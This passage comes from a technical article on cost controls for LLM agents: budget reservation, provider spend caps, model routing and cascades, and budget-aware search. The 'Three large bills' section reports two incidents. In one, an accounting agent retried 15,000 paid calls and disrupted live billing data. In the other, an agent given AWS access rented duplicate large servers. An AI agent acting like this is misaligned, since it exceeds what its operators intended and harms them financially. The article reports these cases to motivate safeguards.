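    unlock the budget
    return allowed

settle(worst_cost, actual_cost):
    lock the budget
    reserved = reserved - worst_cost
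    spent = spent + actual_cost
    unlock the budget
```

The first two agents now reserve 40 cents between them, and the layer blocks the third because only 10 cents remain. If the first two calls end up costing 12 cents each, 26 cents are available and the third agent can retry. The layer holds the lock only while it does the arithmetic, so the calls can still run in parallel. If the agents run on different machines, the record has to be in a database they all use.

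### Limits at gateways and cloud providers

LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* describes a gateway that lets developers cap the number of model calls and the dollars spent in each session. The gateway checks the session's spending before each call and adds the call's cost after it succeeds, so a session can exceed its budget. In the documentation's example, a session with a $5 budget ends at $5.0032.

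That overshoot is tiny because only one call was in progress. The documentation doesn't describe reserving budget for calls in progress, so calls that start together could all pass the check, as in the race above. The gateway identifies a session by a label that the agent's program sends. Developers should set LiteLLM to refuse calls without a label, but a program that creates a new label after each restart would still get a new budget each time.

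Cloud providers have recently added caps of their own. Earlier tools mostly sent alerts, and Google Cloud acknowledges that many companies had to build their own enforcement, sometimes by disconnecting the account's means of payment. In July 2026, Nambi (2026) announced monthly spending caps in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*. Each cap covers one service in one project. Nambi writes that for AI services, the cap takes effect within minutes of spending reaching the limit.

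According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, Google pauses new requests to a service when spending reaches the cap but completes requests in progress. The customer pays for any usage before the pause takes effect, so Google recommends setting the cap slightly below the true limit. The cap doesn't delete data or stop continuing charges such as storage. It is available for Google's model services and for two services that run applications, but not for ordinary virtual machines.

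In September 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced a similar limit that pauses a project for the rest of the month. According to *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* (Willison, 2026), only a limited number of customers had access to it by early October.

| Limit | What it covers | Likely overshoot | When the count starts again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's session cap | Model tokens in one session | The request in progress | Only with a new session |
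| Docker's budget | All priced model use in one session | The turn in progress | With a new session or after a restart |
| LiteLLM's session budget | Calls through the gateway under one label | All calls in progress | After an hour by default, or with a new label |
| Google Cloud's spend cap | One service in one project | Several minutes of use | Every month |

The last column matters for long runs. LiteLLM's documentation doesn't specify whether the hour is counted from the first call or the latest one. If it starts at the first, a loop like the eleven-day one in Ye and Tan's paper could spend $5 in each of 264 hours, or $1,320 in total. If it starts at the latest, an agent that waits more than an hour for someone's approval would resume with a full budget. Developers can lengthen the period and should make it longer than any run.

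A customer who lifts Google's cap to restore service needs to raise the amount too, or the cap won't trigger again that month. Moving the project to another billing account deletes the cap.

Some spending goes uncounted. Docker counts a model as free if it doesn't know the price, though it shows a warning and lets the developer enter the price. Anthropic's platform is safer because it refuses to create a capped session if any model in the session lacks a public price. LiteLLM adds costs only for successful calls, so its total would omit a failed attempt that the provider charged for. A reliable layer stores its total in a database under the task's identifier, keeps it until the task ends and counts every attempt, including retries.

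### Three large bills

*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes an incident that involved no attacker, taken from *AI risk and resilience* (Mandiant, 2026), a report by Google Cloud's security business. A financial company had an agent that corrected discrepancies in its accounting ledger. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to fix the record, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour and running up a bill of about $50,000. It also disrupted live transactions, because it could write directly to the company's billing databases.

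The calls averaged about $3.30, so a $50 cap on the run would have stopped the agent after roughly 15 of them. A provider's cap would have acted much more slowly, and at this rate of spending a five-minute delay costs over $4,000. Churchill recommends limiting the rate of calls as well as the total. At no more than 20 calls a minute, the agent would have spent about $4,000 in the hour instead of $50,000, giving someone more time to notice. Neither limit would have made the first few database changes safe, since that requires a rule about what the agent may write.

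The second case involved DN42, a network that hobbyists run to experiment with internet routing. Lan Tian (2026) documented the incident in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, and InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* summarizes the costs. The operator gave an agent full access to an AWS account and a deadline for scanning the network. The agent rented five servers with 48 virtual processors each, along with other equipment, then repeated the setup several times, creating duplicates. The operator found out a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. Community members estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

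A token budget wouldn't have helped, because the money went to servers. Alerts based on AWS billing data wouldn't have helped much either, because the data can be up to 24 hours old, according to InfoQ. An alert on server launches would have been much faster, since AWS records them within minutes. An account policy that blocks large servers would have prevented the purchase.

A control layer can also reserve the full cost of a launch before allowing it. If a server costs $2 an hour and may run for a day, the layer sets aside $48. This works only if the layer also shuts the server down on time, because the charges continue after the agent stops.

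In the third case, the spending didn't come from an agent. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* reports that Jesse Davies, an AI consultant in Australia, had set a budget of A$10, which only triggered alerts. Overnight, someone sent more than 60,000 requests through an application that Davies had published months earlier, and the bill reached A$25,672.86, or about US$18,400.

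Davies says the attacker did not steal his key. The application was open to anyone who found its address, and Google's software signed each request with the key stored inside it. Google had charged A$10,000 to his card by the time the alert arrived, and it charged another A$15,000 while he was talking to customer support. The account started with a $2,000 limit, but when spending passed $1,000, Google automatically moved it to a tier with a limit of at least $20,000. Google appears to have waived the charges.

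Stolen keys cause similar bills. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that usually paid AWS $10 to $15 a month but was charged $14,000 in one day after attackers took its keys. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports that such attacks have cost victims hundreds of thousands of dollars. A provider's cap can prevent these bills, but a layer inside the agent's program can't, because the attacker's requests never pass through that layer. This is the main reason to have a provider's cap even when every agent already has its own limit.

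### Whether hard caps should be the default

Willison argues that services that charge by use should, by default, cut customers off at a set monthly amount. Coding agents make it much easier to start something that costs money, and a warning email doesn't help someone who is asleep when it arrives. Willison would let customers remove the cap by ticking a prominent box that makes them responsible for further charges.

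The main objection to a cap is that the application will return errors to customers once it reaches its budget. Willison expects most businesses would still prefer errors to a surprise bill of $10,000 or more.

That is probably true of personal projects, tests and internal agents, where an interruption does little harm. It is less clear for a business that depends on the service. If an online shop earns $2,000 a day and a monthly cap shuts it down on the 20th, it could lose $20,000 in sales by the end of the month. With a cap, an attacker can also easily take the service offline by sending requests until the budget runs out. A hard A$10 cap would have saved Davies from the bill, but the attacker could have shut down his application almost immediately.

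These costs are a reason to set the cap carefully, but they don't justify having none, since very few businesses would knowingly accept an unlimited bill. A shop that normally spends $3,000 a month on models could set its monthly cap at $10,000, with alerts at lower amounts and someone on call who can raise the cap. Tight limits belong on individual runs, because when one customer's request reaches a $1 cap, only that request stops, and a person can resume it if the work is worth more.

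## Deciding whether to call a model, and which one

A run can stay within its budget and still waste most of it by using an expensive model for steps that a cheaper model or ordinary code could do just as well.

### Steps that need no model

Ordinary code can do a step if someone can write down exactly how. It can add up an invoice, convert a date or look up an order in a database at almost no cost, with the same result every time.

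In an agent, the larger saving often comes from removing turns. If the layer reruns the tests as soon as an edit finishes and returns both results together, the model doesn't have to request the tests. This saves a call, which cost 2.4 cents in the earlier Opus 5.5 example. *TurnCost* (Kumar, 2026) recalculated the cost of 600 recorded coding runs and found that the number of turns accounted for 84 percent of the variation in log cost. Part of this relationship is automatic, because every turn adds to the total cost.

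Shortening long tool results may not need a model either. Kumar compared summarizing them with a cheap model to cutting them off with code, and the savings never differed by more than 0.17 percentage points at the study's standard prices. A summary may keep more of the useful information, but Kumar didn't test this.

A layer can also reuse stored answers. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) describes an early system that did this for similar questions. This is risky because similar questions can have different answers. For example, two customers may ask whether they can return the same jacket and need different answers because they bought it on different dates. If reusing an answer saves a 20-cent call but introduces an error one time in a hundred, it loses money on average when an error costs more than $20. It is safer to reuse an answer only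 when the facts that determine it match, such as the purchase date and the version of the returns policy.

### Routing and cascading

If a step needs a model, the layer can choose one by routing or by cascading. Routing picks the model before the call, based on the question or the record so far. Cascading calls a cheap model first, checks its answer, and calls a stronger model if the answer fails. *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) introduced the language-model cascade and matched the best single model's performance at up to 98 percent lower cost.

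Suppose a cheap call costs 2 cents, a check 1 cent and a strong call 20 cents, and 40 percent of questions need the strong model. A router that always chose correctly would spend an average of 9.2 cents per question, plus its own running cost. A cascade would spend 11 cents, because it checks every cheap answer and wastes a cheap call on each hard question. In return, the cascade can examine the cheap model's answer, whereas a router has to predict how well that model will do.

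Many routers use the strong model whenever the cheap model's expected quality is below a fixed level. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) shows how this can waste money. Suppose the strong model would raise quality from 0.79 to 0.80 on one type of question and from 0.81 to 1.00 on another, at the same extra cost. A cutoff of 0.80 sends only the first type to the strong model and gains 0.01, although upgrading the second type would gain 0.19. A router should instead rank questions by improvement per dollar.

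The router also has to distinguish easy questions from hard ones. Suppose the cheap model answers 90 percent of questions correctly, the strong model answers 99 percent correctly, and the builder needs 98 percent. If the router can't tell which questions are easy, it has to send about 89 percent of all questions to the strong model, even if its estimate of the cheap model's accuracy is exactly right. At the prices above, that saves 2 cents out of 20.

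Current routers are not very good at choosing models. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared routing methods on 21 datasets with 33 models, and several recent methods, including commercial products, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. According to *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026), the best single model in that benchmark averaged 68.0, the best router averaged 71.9, and a perfect choice of model for every question would have averaged 91.6. *RouterArena* (2025) tested 12 routers and found that they don't use cheap models enough.

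Builders can start with a nearest-neighbour router, which picks the model that did best on the most similar past questions. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) cites earlier work in which a well-tuned version matched the best learned routers. A more complex router is worth using only if it does better on the builder's own questions.

### The break-even for a cascade

Let c_w be the cost of the cheap call, c_k the cost of the check, c_s the cost of the strong call and a the share of cheap answers that the layer accepts. A cascade costs less than always calling the strong model if

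$$c_w + c_k + (1-a)\,c_s < c_s \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad a > \frac{c_w + c_k}{c_s}$$

If the cheap model costs 2 cents, the check 1 cent and the strong model 20 cents, the layer has to accept more than 15 percent of the cheap model's answers to save money over always using the strong model. If it accepts 60 percent, the average cost is 11 cents. If it accepts only 10 percent, the average is 21 cents, a cent more than always using the strong model. Elbakoury and colleagues derive the same condition but leave out the cost of the check. That would lower the threshold to 10 percent, so a cascade that loses a cent per query would appear to break even.

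The cascade also makes costs less predictable. A question costs either 3 or 23 cents, so a layer that reserves enough money for the worst case has to set aside 23 cents per question.

Once the cheap model has answered, the 2 cents for its call are already spent. The layer should therefore compare the expected improvement from calling the strong model with the full 20-cent price of that call. If a correct answer is worth $1 and escalating would raise the chance of one by 19 percentage points, the expected gain is only 19 cents, so the layer should keep the cheap model's answer. If its builder had used the 18-cent difference between the two models' prices instead, the layer would escalate and lose a cent on average. Elbakoury and colleagues warn that this mistake systematically causes too many escalations.

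### Wrongly accepted answers

The break-even above ignores mistakes. Let e_w be the error rate among the cheap answers that the layer accepts, e_s the strong model's error rate on the same questions, and L the cost of a wrong answer. The cascade is then worthwhile if

$$a\,\big[\,c_s - (e_w - e_s)\,L\,\big] > c_w + c_k$$

Questions that the layer escalates don't affect the comparison of errors, because the strong model answers them either way. If 10 percent of the accepted answers are wrong and the strong model would have got 2 percent of those questions wrong, the required acceptance rate rises quickly with the cost of an error:

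| Cost of a wrong answer | Acceptance rate needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 15% |
| $0.50 | 19% |
| $1.00 | 25% |
| $2.00 | 75% |
| $2.50 or more | No rate is high enough |

A cascade that accepts 60 percent of answers is therefore worthwhile only if an error costs less than about $1.88. If a better check cut the error rate among accepted answers to 4 percent at the same price and acceptance rate, the limit would rise to $7.50.

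The kind of check matters more than its pass rate. Elbakoury and colleagues give the example of a model that extracts the account number and total from an invoice. Code can confirm that both fields exist and that the total is a number, but a wrong account number would still pass. Comparing the values with the text of the invoice would catch many more errors. With a perfect check, a cascade can be more accurate than either of its models. If each model is right half the time, independently of the other, the pair is right 75 percent of the time.

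*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) tested cascades on hard mathematics questions, with the cheap model judging its own answers. When delay was ignored, the strong model alone was usually the better choice once an error cost more than 10 cents. One cascade was still better at $10,000 per error. Its first model, Llama 3.1 405B, was less accurate than a smaller Llama model but much better at detecting its own mistakes. Llama 3.1 405B also graded the experiment, which may have biased the results in its favor, though it had the correct answers when grading.

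Zellinger and Thomson conclude that builders should usually use the most powerful model, since errors cost far more than model calls. That is sound for their questions, which cost at most about 10 cents each to answer, but less convincing for an agent whose runs cost dollars.

*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, a 2026 paper on scoring educational assessments, also shows why the check is important. It reports savings of 76 percent for a cascade of Claude models and 49 percent for a cascade of GPT models, with no statistically significant loss of quality. A cascade of Gemini models saved 81 percent, but its quality fell significantly because the small model's confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right.

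An accurate check can be too expensive to use. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had models predict which coding runs would fail so that a program could end them early. Claude Opus 5 made the best predictions, but its judgments cost more than the work they avoided, so using it raised the cost per solved problem by 35 percent.

Builders should also compare a cascade with the cheap model alone. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026), a cascade for checking claims against sources cost 61 times as much as its cheap stage alone. It was 0.8 percentage points more accurate, but the confidence interval ran from a 3.4-point loss to a 4.9-point gain. The cascade approved 19 percent of unsupported claims, compared with 23 percent for the cheap stage, which could justify the cost if such approvals are very harmful.

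A cascade usually needs only two models. In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) found that two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 points more accurate than choosing a single model. Allowing more than two models didn't help in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points.

### A controller that delegates to paid experts

Jin, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Performance and Budget of a Centralized Multi-agent LLM System*, trained a small model to decide when to pay for a larger one. The controller, Qwen2.5-7B, reads a mathematics problem and either answers it or sends questions to GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4.1 or o3, listed here from cheapest to most expensive. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher rewards. The prompt states a low, medium or high budget, and the reward for a run with cost C and budget B is

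$$r = \begin{cases} \text{accuracy} & \text{if } C \le B \\ 0 & \text{if } C > B \end{cases}$$

B was 0.1 cents per question in low mode, 0.6 cents in medium mode and $1,000, which is effectively unlimited, in high mode. The table gives the results on a general set of 500 problems and a much harder set of 30:

| | MATH 500: accuracy | Total cost | AIME 2025: accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
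| GPT-4.1-nano alone | 81.6% | $0.19 | 18.8% | $0.04 |
| o3 alone | 93.8% | $5.64 | 84.2% | $2.05 |
| Controller, low | 90.0% | $4.65 | 72.5% | $1.98 |
| Controller, medium | 94.0% | $6.25 | 79.2% | $2.33 |
| Controller, high | 95.8% | $5.87 | 86.7% | $2.40 |

High mode was more accurate than o3 alone on all four of the paper's test sets and cost up to 17 percent more. Low mode is much less attractive because it was only 3 to 21 percent cheaper than o3 and always less accurate. On MATH 500, it saved 99 cents but got 19 fewer answers right, which is worthwhile only if a correct answer is worth less than about 5 cents.

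The controller also didn't keep to its budgets. Low mode averaged 0.93 cents per question on MATH 500, more than nine times its limit, and medium mode cost more than high mode. The reward is only a soft limit, because nothing blocks an expensive call after training. In a separate experiment, Jin and colleagues compared a prompt that banned expert calls in low mode with one that only discouraged them. The controller learned to make some expert calls with the looser prompt but made none throughout under the ban, which a control layer can also enforce with one line of code.

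### A learned choice among workflows

*CB-Orchestrator* (Sun, Shang and colleagues, 2026) chooses a whole workflow for each question instead of a model. A model first writes a pool of workflows from training questions and repairs those that fail. One workflow might write and run a program, while another generates several solutions and takes a vote. For MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the pool contained 68 workflows, and Sun and colleagues used about 30 of them to train the selector.

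They treat the choice as a contextual bandit problem, in which a program sees a question, picks one option and learns only how well that option did. A small neural network estimates f, the chance that workflow w will answer question q correctly. During training, the program picks the workflow with the highest value of

$$f(q,w) + \alpha\,u(q,w)$$

where u is larger for unfamiliar combinations of question and workflow, and α sets the weight of this bonus. Without the bonus, the program might settle on a workflow that did well early and never discover a better one. After training, it uses f alone.

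The system averaged 81.4 percent on four mathematics and programming benchmarks, against 79.8 percent for the best rival. On MATH, a version with 800 rounds of training took 3.8 million tokens to build and train, against the rival's 5.4 million. But it used 2.32 million tokens to answer the test questions, to the rival's 2.16 million, so the saving would disappear after about ten passes through the test set. The reward measures only whether the answer is right. A builder with a budget could subtract each workflow's cost from its reward, so the selector learns to avoid an expensive workflow when a cheaper one would work.

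### Using the first turns of a coding run

A bug report often doesn't show whether the fix is one line or a redesign. *SWE-Router* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets a cheap model work on the bug for one to four turns before deciding whether to switch to a strong one. A separate 7-billion-parameter model, trained on earlier runs and their outcomes, reads the partial run and estimates the chance that the cheap model will succeed. If the estimate is above a threshold, the cheap model continues; otherwise, the strong model starts again from the bug report.

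The potential savings are large. Son and colleagues ran three models on all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | Solved | Total cost | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 55.6% | $16.60 | 3¢ |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 62.4% | $22.60 | 5¢ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.4% | $391.30 | 78¢ |

Gemini solved 40 more problems than DeepSeek for $369 more, or about $9.20 per extra problem. If a perfect check sent only DeepSeek's 188 failures to Gemini, the total would be about $170 at Gemini's average cost, and the two models together would solve at least as many problems as Gemini alone.

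On 100 held-out problems, the learned estimate ranked a successful run above a failed one only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A version that read only the bug report did equally well. Even so, reading the partial run improved the paper's main score, which measures how many problems the system solves at each level of cost. With DeepSeek as the cheap model, the score rose from 0.63 to between 0.72 and 0.78.

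On a second test set, made of bugs inserted into working code, the version with GPT-5 mini scored at most 0.55 with partial runs and 0.63 without them. Son and colleagues attribute this to differences between the code repositories. The gain in the favourable test could also be partly luck, because that test had only 100 problems and the predictions themselves did not improve.

Son and colleagues prove that the extra information can't make the best possible decision worse. The proof leaves out the cost of the exploratory turns and assumes perfect use of the information, so it doesn't guarantee that a trained estimate will help.

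*Scrouting* (2026) notes that restarting discards what the cheap model found. Son and colleagues restart because a strong model tends to repeat a weaker model's mistakes after reading its reasoning.

### Choosing a model for each step

Choosing a model for each step is harder than choosing one for each question, because mistakes carry over to later steps. If a cheap model misreads an error message in step 2, a strong model in step 3 starts from the wrong diagnosis. *AgentRouter* (2026) states formally that the quality of a run isn't the sum of separate qualities for its steps, so a router can't optimize each step on its own.

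Switching models also loses the cached record, as noted earlier. Kumar gives a simple test. With a long record, moving a step to a cheaper model saves money only if that model's uncached input price is below the strong model's price for cached input. At the Anthropic prices given earlier, a step with 500 output tokens in a run that has so far used Opus 5.5 would cost:

| Length of the record | Opus 5.5, cached | Sonnet 5.5, uncached | Haiku 5.5, uncached |
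|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 tokens | 2.0¢ | 10.5¢ | 0.5¢ |
| 120,000 tokens | 3.4¢ | 24.5¢ | 6.1¢ |

Sonnet's list prices are half of Opus's, but using Sonnet for this one step costs at least five times as much as using Opus. Haiku saves money on the shorter record but costs more than Opus on the longer one, where Haiku's higher price applies. If the agent switched permanently to Sonnet at 50,000 tokens, it would take about 11 more calls to recover the cost of caching the record again.

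Switching models can still be worthwhile when it means losing the cache. *Switchcraft* (2026) compared routing policies for conversations in which models call tools, taking caching into account. Choosing a model only on the first turn cost 19.2 percent less than choosing on every turn, but the answers were 5.7 percentage points less accurate. *TwinRouterBench* (2026) lists two more concerns about switching. A model may behave unpredictably when it continues a record that another model wrote, and models from different families may expect different formats for tool calls.

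Learning which model to call from a run's outcome is also hard. If a ten-step run fails after a cheap model handled steps 2, 5 and 7, the failure doesn't show which of those steps, if any, caused it. Testing every assignment of two models to ten steps would take 1,024 runs, and more if each one needed repeating. Jin and colleagues' reward has this weakness because it is zero for any run that goes over budget, regardless of which call was wasteful.

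For most agents, the layer should therefore choose a model once per run and change it only on clear evidence of failure. It can still give a cheap model a self-contained subtask, such as summarizing one document, and send it only that document. This keeps the main model's cache intact, and the layer can check the result before adding it to the record.

### Hand-written thresholds and learned policies

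| | Hand-written threshold | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Setup cost | Enough test questions to measure acceptance and errors | Many runs with known outcomes, plus training |
| Cost per decision | Almost nothing, apart from any check | A small network or a model call |
| Transparency | The log can show the numbers behind each choice | The log shows the choice and perhaps a score |
| When prices change | Someone updates the price and the cutoff | Retraining, if the training reward included cost |
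| When a model changes | Someone measures acceptance and errors again | Usually new runs and retraining |

Price changes can reverse a decision. In the earlier example, with errors costing $1, the cascade was worthwhile above an acceptance rate of 25 percent. If the strong model's price fell from 20 cents to 10, no acceptance rate would justify the cascade. A layer that computes the cutoff from current prices would stop using the cascade immediately, but Jin and colleagues' controller would keep using the policy it learned at the old prices.

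SWE-Router is easier to maintain because it keeps the learned estimate separate from the threshold. After a price change, the builder only has to adjust the threshold. The estimate concerns only the cheap model, so a new cheap model requires retraining but a new strong model doesn't. Son and colleagues spent between $105 and $131 on runs for each cheap model they used.

For most builders, the best design combines a learned estimate with explicit arithmetic, because learned policies can pick up patterns that no one would think to write down. *SCX Router* (2026), for example, predicts how well each model will do, calculates the cost of the next request from current prices and the state of the cache, and combines the two with a fixed weight. It also breaks ties in a fixed order, so the same inputs always produce the same choice.

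Either kind of policy can perform well on average and still fail seriously on some questions. Elbakoury and colleagues describe a cheap model that is right 99 percent of the time but always fails on one type of question about drug interactions. A rule should send that type to the strong model regardless of the estimate.

Acceptance and error rates also change as users ask different questions, so the layer should keep measuring them. It can send a random 2 percent of accepted answers to the strong model as well, which costs 0.4 cents per accepted answer at the prices above. A person can then review the disagreements.

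## Deciding whether to search again

A research agent's bill depends on which model it uses and how often it searches. The agent can err by answering before it has enough evidence or by continuing to search when further results no longer improve the answer.

Liu and colleagues observed early answering on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions that take persistent web browsing to answer. A plain agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro ran an average of 13.8 searches per question with a limit of 30, and 14.2 with a limit of 100. Even with the higher limit, it answered only about one question in eight correctly. It left most of its searches unused because it had either settled on an answer or got stuck.

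*HotelQuEST*, a benchmark of 214 hotel searches, shows the opposite mistake. Agents were more accurate than traditional search methods but cost far more, partly because they made redundant tool calls.

These mistakes rarely cost the same. Suppose a correct answer is worth $1 and a search costs 2 cents. An unnecessary search wastes 2 cents, but skipping a search that would have raised the chance of a correct answer by 10 percentage points loses an average of 8 cents, after subtracting the 2 cents saved. The layer should search more readily when a correct answer is worth more.

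### Showing the agent what it has left

The simplest method leaves the decision to the model but gives it better information. Liu and colleagues' Budget Tracker adds a short notice after each tool result, listing how many searches and page visits the agent has used and how many remain. Instructions at the start of the run recommend a style of searching for each level of the budget:

| Budget left | Searches per step | Pages per step | Aim |
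|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 3 to 5 | Up to 2 or 3 | Explore broadly |
| 30% to 70% | 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | Fill the main gaps |
| 10% to 30% | 1 | At most 1 | Confirm one fact or answer |
| Under 10% | One search or one page, only if essential | | Answer, or report that there is no answer |

The notice needs few tokens, and its position after the tool result keeps the provider's cache usable.

On BrowseComp, the agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro produced these results per question:

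| Limit per tool | Notice | Accuracy | Searches | Pages read | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2¢ |
| 100 | No | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9¢ |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8¢ |

With the notice and a limit of 10, the agent was about as accurate as it had been with a limit of 100 and no notice, and it cost 31 percent less. The saving comes from the lower limit, because at the same limit of 10 the notice raised the cost from 5.2 to 6.8 cents. Still, adding the notice cost about 64 cents for each extra correct answer, compared with about $2 for raising the limit to 100. The agent with the notice read almost twice as many pages, which may explain the gain in accuracy, since a search result shows only a snippet of each page.

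Liu and colleagues also compared agents with and without the notice at a limit of 100, using three models and three sets of questions. The notice raised accuracy in all nine comparisons, by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points. Several of these gains are no larger than the variation between repeated runs, but it is unlikely that all nine comparisons would show a gain by chance.

The three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, are old, dating from 2025. Their BrowseComp scores were low even for that year, when OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent trained for this kind of work, scored 51.5 percent. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how many questions a current agent would get right. The comparison between agents with and without the notice is more useful.

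A test with a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, suggests that the notice still helps. With a limit of 50 tool calls, the notice raised the share of software problems solved in SWE-bench Verified from 36.8 to 55.4 percent at almost the same cost. With a limit of 70, it raised the share from 63.0 to 70.0 percent and the cost by 8 percent.

The notice probably worked differently in this test than on BrowseComp. The plain coding agent used an average of 46 of its 50 calls, so many runs must have hit the limit before the fix was ready. An agent told that the limit is close can submit what it has. On BrowseComp, the plain agent with a high limit had many calls left and needed prompting to use them.

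One weakness of the notice is that its recommendations depend on the share of the budget left, not on the question. With a limit of 10, it stops recommending the broadest search style after a single batch of four searches. With a limit of 100, it can still recommend broad exploration after 30 searches, even if the question is easy. This is another reason to set separate budgets for different types of task.

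### Checking the answer before accepting it

A layer can also push an agent to continue whenever it tries to answer. Liu and colleagues did this by sending the agent a standard message saying that it had tool calls left and should consult more sources. With this message alone, the agent's accuracy rose for a while and then levelled off, but it rose further when the agent also had the budget notice.

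That message is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. BATS, Liu and colleagues' full system, checks the answer first. It starts by dividing a question's clues into those that can produce candidates and those that can only confirm one. For a question about a novelist who was born in 1931 and once owned a lighthouse, the agent would begin with the profession and birth year, then use the lighthouse to test each candidate. To avoid repeating steps, it keeps a checklist of which ones are finished, failed or pending and how many calls each one used.

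When the agent proposes an answer, the model goes through the question's conditions and marks each as satisfied, contradicted or impossible to verify so far. It then makes one of three decisions:

- Accept the answer if it satisfies every condition.
- Continue on the same path if a few conditions remain unverified, the reasoning is sound and enough budget is left to check them.
- Change direction if the evidence contradicts the answer, if searches keep failing, or if the budget is too small to repair the current path.

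Before changing direction, the model writes a summary of what it found and why the attempt failed. The next attempt starts from this summary instead of the full record, so the model has less text to process.

With a limit of 100 calls per tool, BATS got 24.6 percent of BrowseComp questions right, almost twice the plain agent's 12.6 percent. But it cost about $1.10 per question, eleven times as much as the plain agent. Each extra correct answer cost about $8.30, so BATS makes sense for valuable questions but not for routine ones.

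Much of this cost arises because BATS keeps making new attempts after it accepts an answer. It continues until one of its budgets runs out, and a model then picks the best of the accepted answers. It averaged 87 searches per question. A version that stopped at the first accepted answer scored 18.7 percent, 5.9 points lower than the full system. A layer meant to prevent unnecessary searches should stop at the first accepted answer.

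The stopping version reached 37 percent accuracy on 289 questions about Chinese websites, at about 23 cents per question. Running the plain agent several times and taking a majority vote cost more than twice as much for a similar result.

Removing the check from the stopping version lowered its BrowseComp score from 18.7 to 15.4 percent, but its scores on the other two sets fell by only 1.4 points and 1 point. Liu and colleagues note that the questions in one of those sets are short and contain few details to verify. Checking is therefore most useful when a request has many explicit conditions, for example that a hotel have a pool, free parking and a price below $150.

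The model that wrote the answer also checks it, so it can miss the same error twice. Its instructions also state that an answer is believed to exist. This is true in a benchmark, but a researcher might ask for a study that nobody has done. A layer for real research should allow a fourth decision, to report that the search found nothing and where the agent looked.

### Choosing which lead to follow

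An agent that follows only one line of enquiry can use up its budget on a dead end. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the Budget-Aware Value Tree, a system in which each step can branch into several alternatives. The system keeps several lines open and decides after each step which one to extend.

After each step, the model scores how much the new evidence added, and the program adds that score to the previous value of the line of reasoning. The model scores only the change because models tend to be overconfident when they judge a whole line of reasoning at once. If the new value passes a threshold, the agent answers. Otherwise, the agent continues that line if the step added something, or tries a different approach from that point if it added nothing.

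The program then picks the next line to extend at random, but favours those with high values. Let V_i be the value of line i, and r the share left of whichever budget is closest to running out. The chance of picking line i is

$$P(i) = \frac{V_i^{1/r}}{\sum_j V_j^{1/r}}$$

The exponent grows as the budget shrinks, so the program gradually stops exploring and concentrates on the best line. For two lines with values of 0.8 and 0.4, the chance of picking the better one is:

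| Budget left | Exponent | Chance of extending the better line |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 67% |
| 50% | 2 | 80% |
| 25% | 4 | 94% |
| 10% | 10 | 99.9% |

If the budget is nearly gone and the agent still has no answer, the program takes the most promising unfinished line and makes the model answer from it, so the run still returns something.

Li and colleagues tested the tree search on four sets of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages, with limits of 5, 10 and 20 tool calls. They compared it with running separate attempts until the limit was reached and taking a majority vote. With GPT-OSS-20B, a small reasoning model, the tree search matched the reference answer exactly on 33.8 percent of questions with 5 calls, while voting did so on 33.4 percent with 20 calls.

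The apparent fourfold saving comes from a comparison with voting, which is a weak baseline at small budgets. Voting needs at least three answers to correct a mistake, and five calls are probably enough for only one or two attempts at such questions. The comparison also omits agents that track their remaining budget and check their own answers, as in BATS.

A test of the separate parts with 10 calls is more informative. Voting scored 26.8 percent, while a tree that picked lines at random scored 21.5 percent because it spread a small budget over too many of them. Adding the progress scores raised the tree's score to 30.9 percent, and making the choice depend on the budget raised it to 38.8 percent. Keeping several lines open therefore lowered the score when there was no good way to choose between them.

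Li and colleagues also prove that, with a large enough budget, the search will almost certainly reach an answer. The proof assumes that some line makes progress at every step and that the model's scores reflect that progress. Reaching an answer here means passing the agent's threshold for answering, so the answer may still be wrong.

### Scoring the next action

Fang and colleagues built their controller on top of this tree search. Before each step, code outside the model compares three actions: searching, decomposing the question and answering. Decomposing also uses a search, but one that targets the missing link between two facts. For each action k, the code calculates

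$$\text{score}(k) = \frac{\max\big(0,\; \text{progress}_k + \text{structure}_k - \text{penalty}_k\big)}{\text{cost}_k}$$

Progress is an estimate from the model's own evaluation of the run. Structure combines signals such as an unresolved link, repeated searches that found nothing new, or a well-supported answer. The penalty makes searching and decomposing less attractive as the budget shrinks. For answering, the penalty can be negative, which makes it a bonus.

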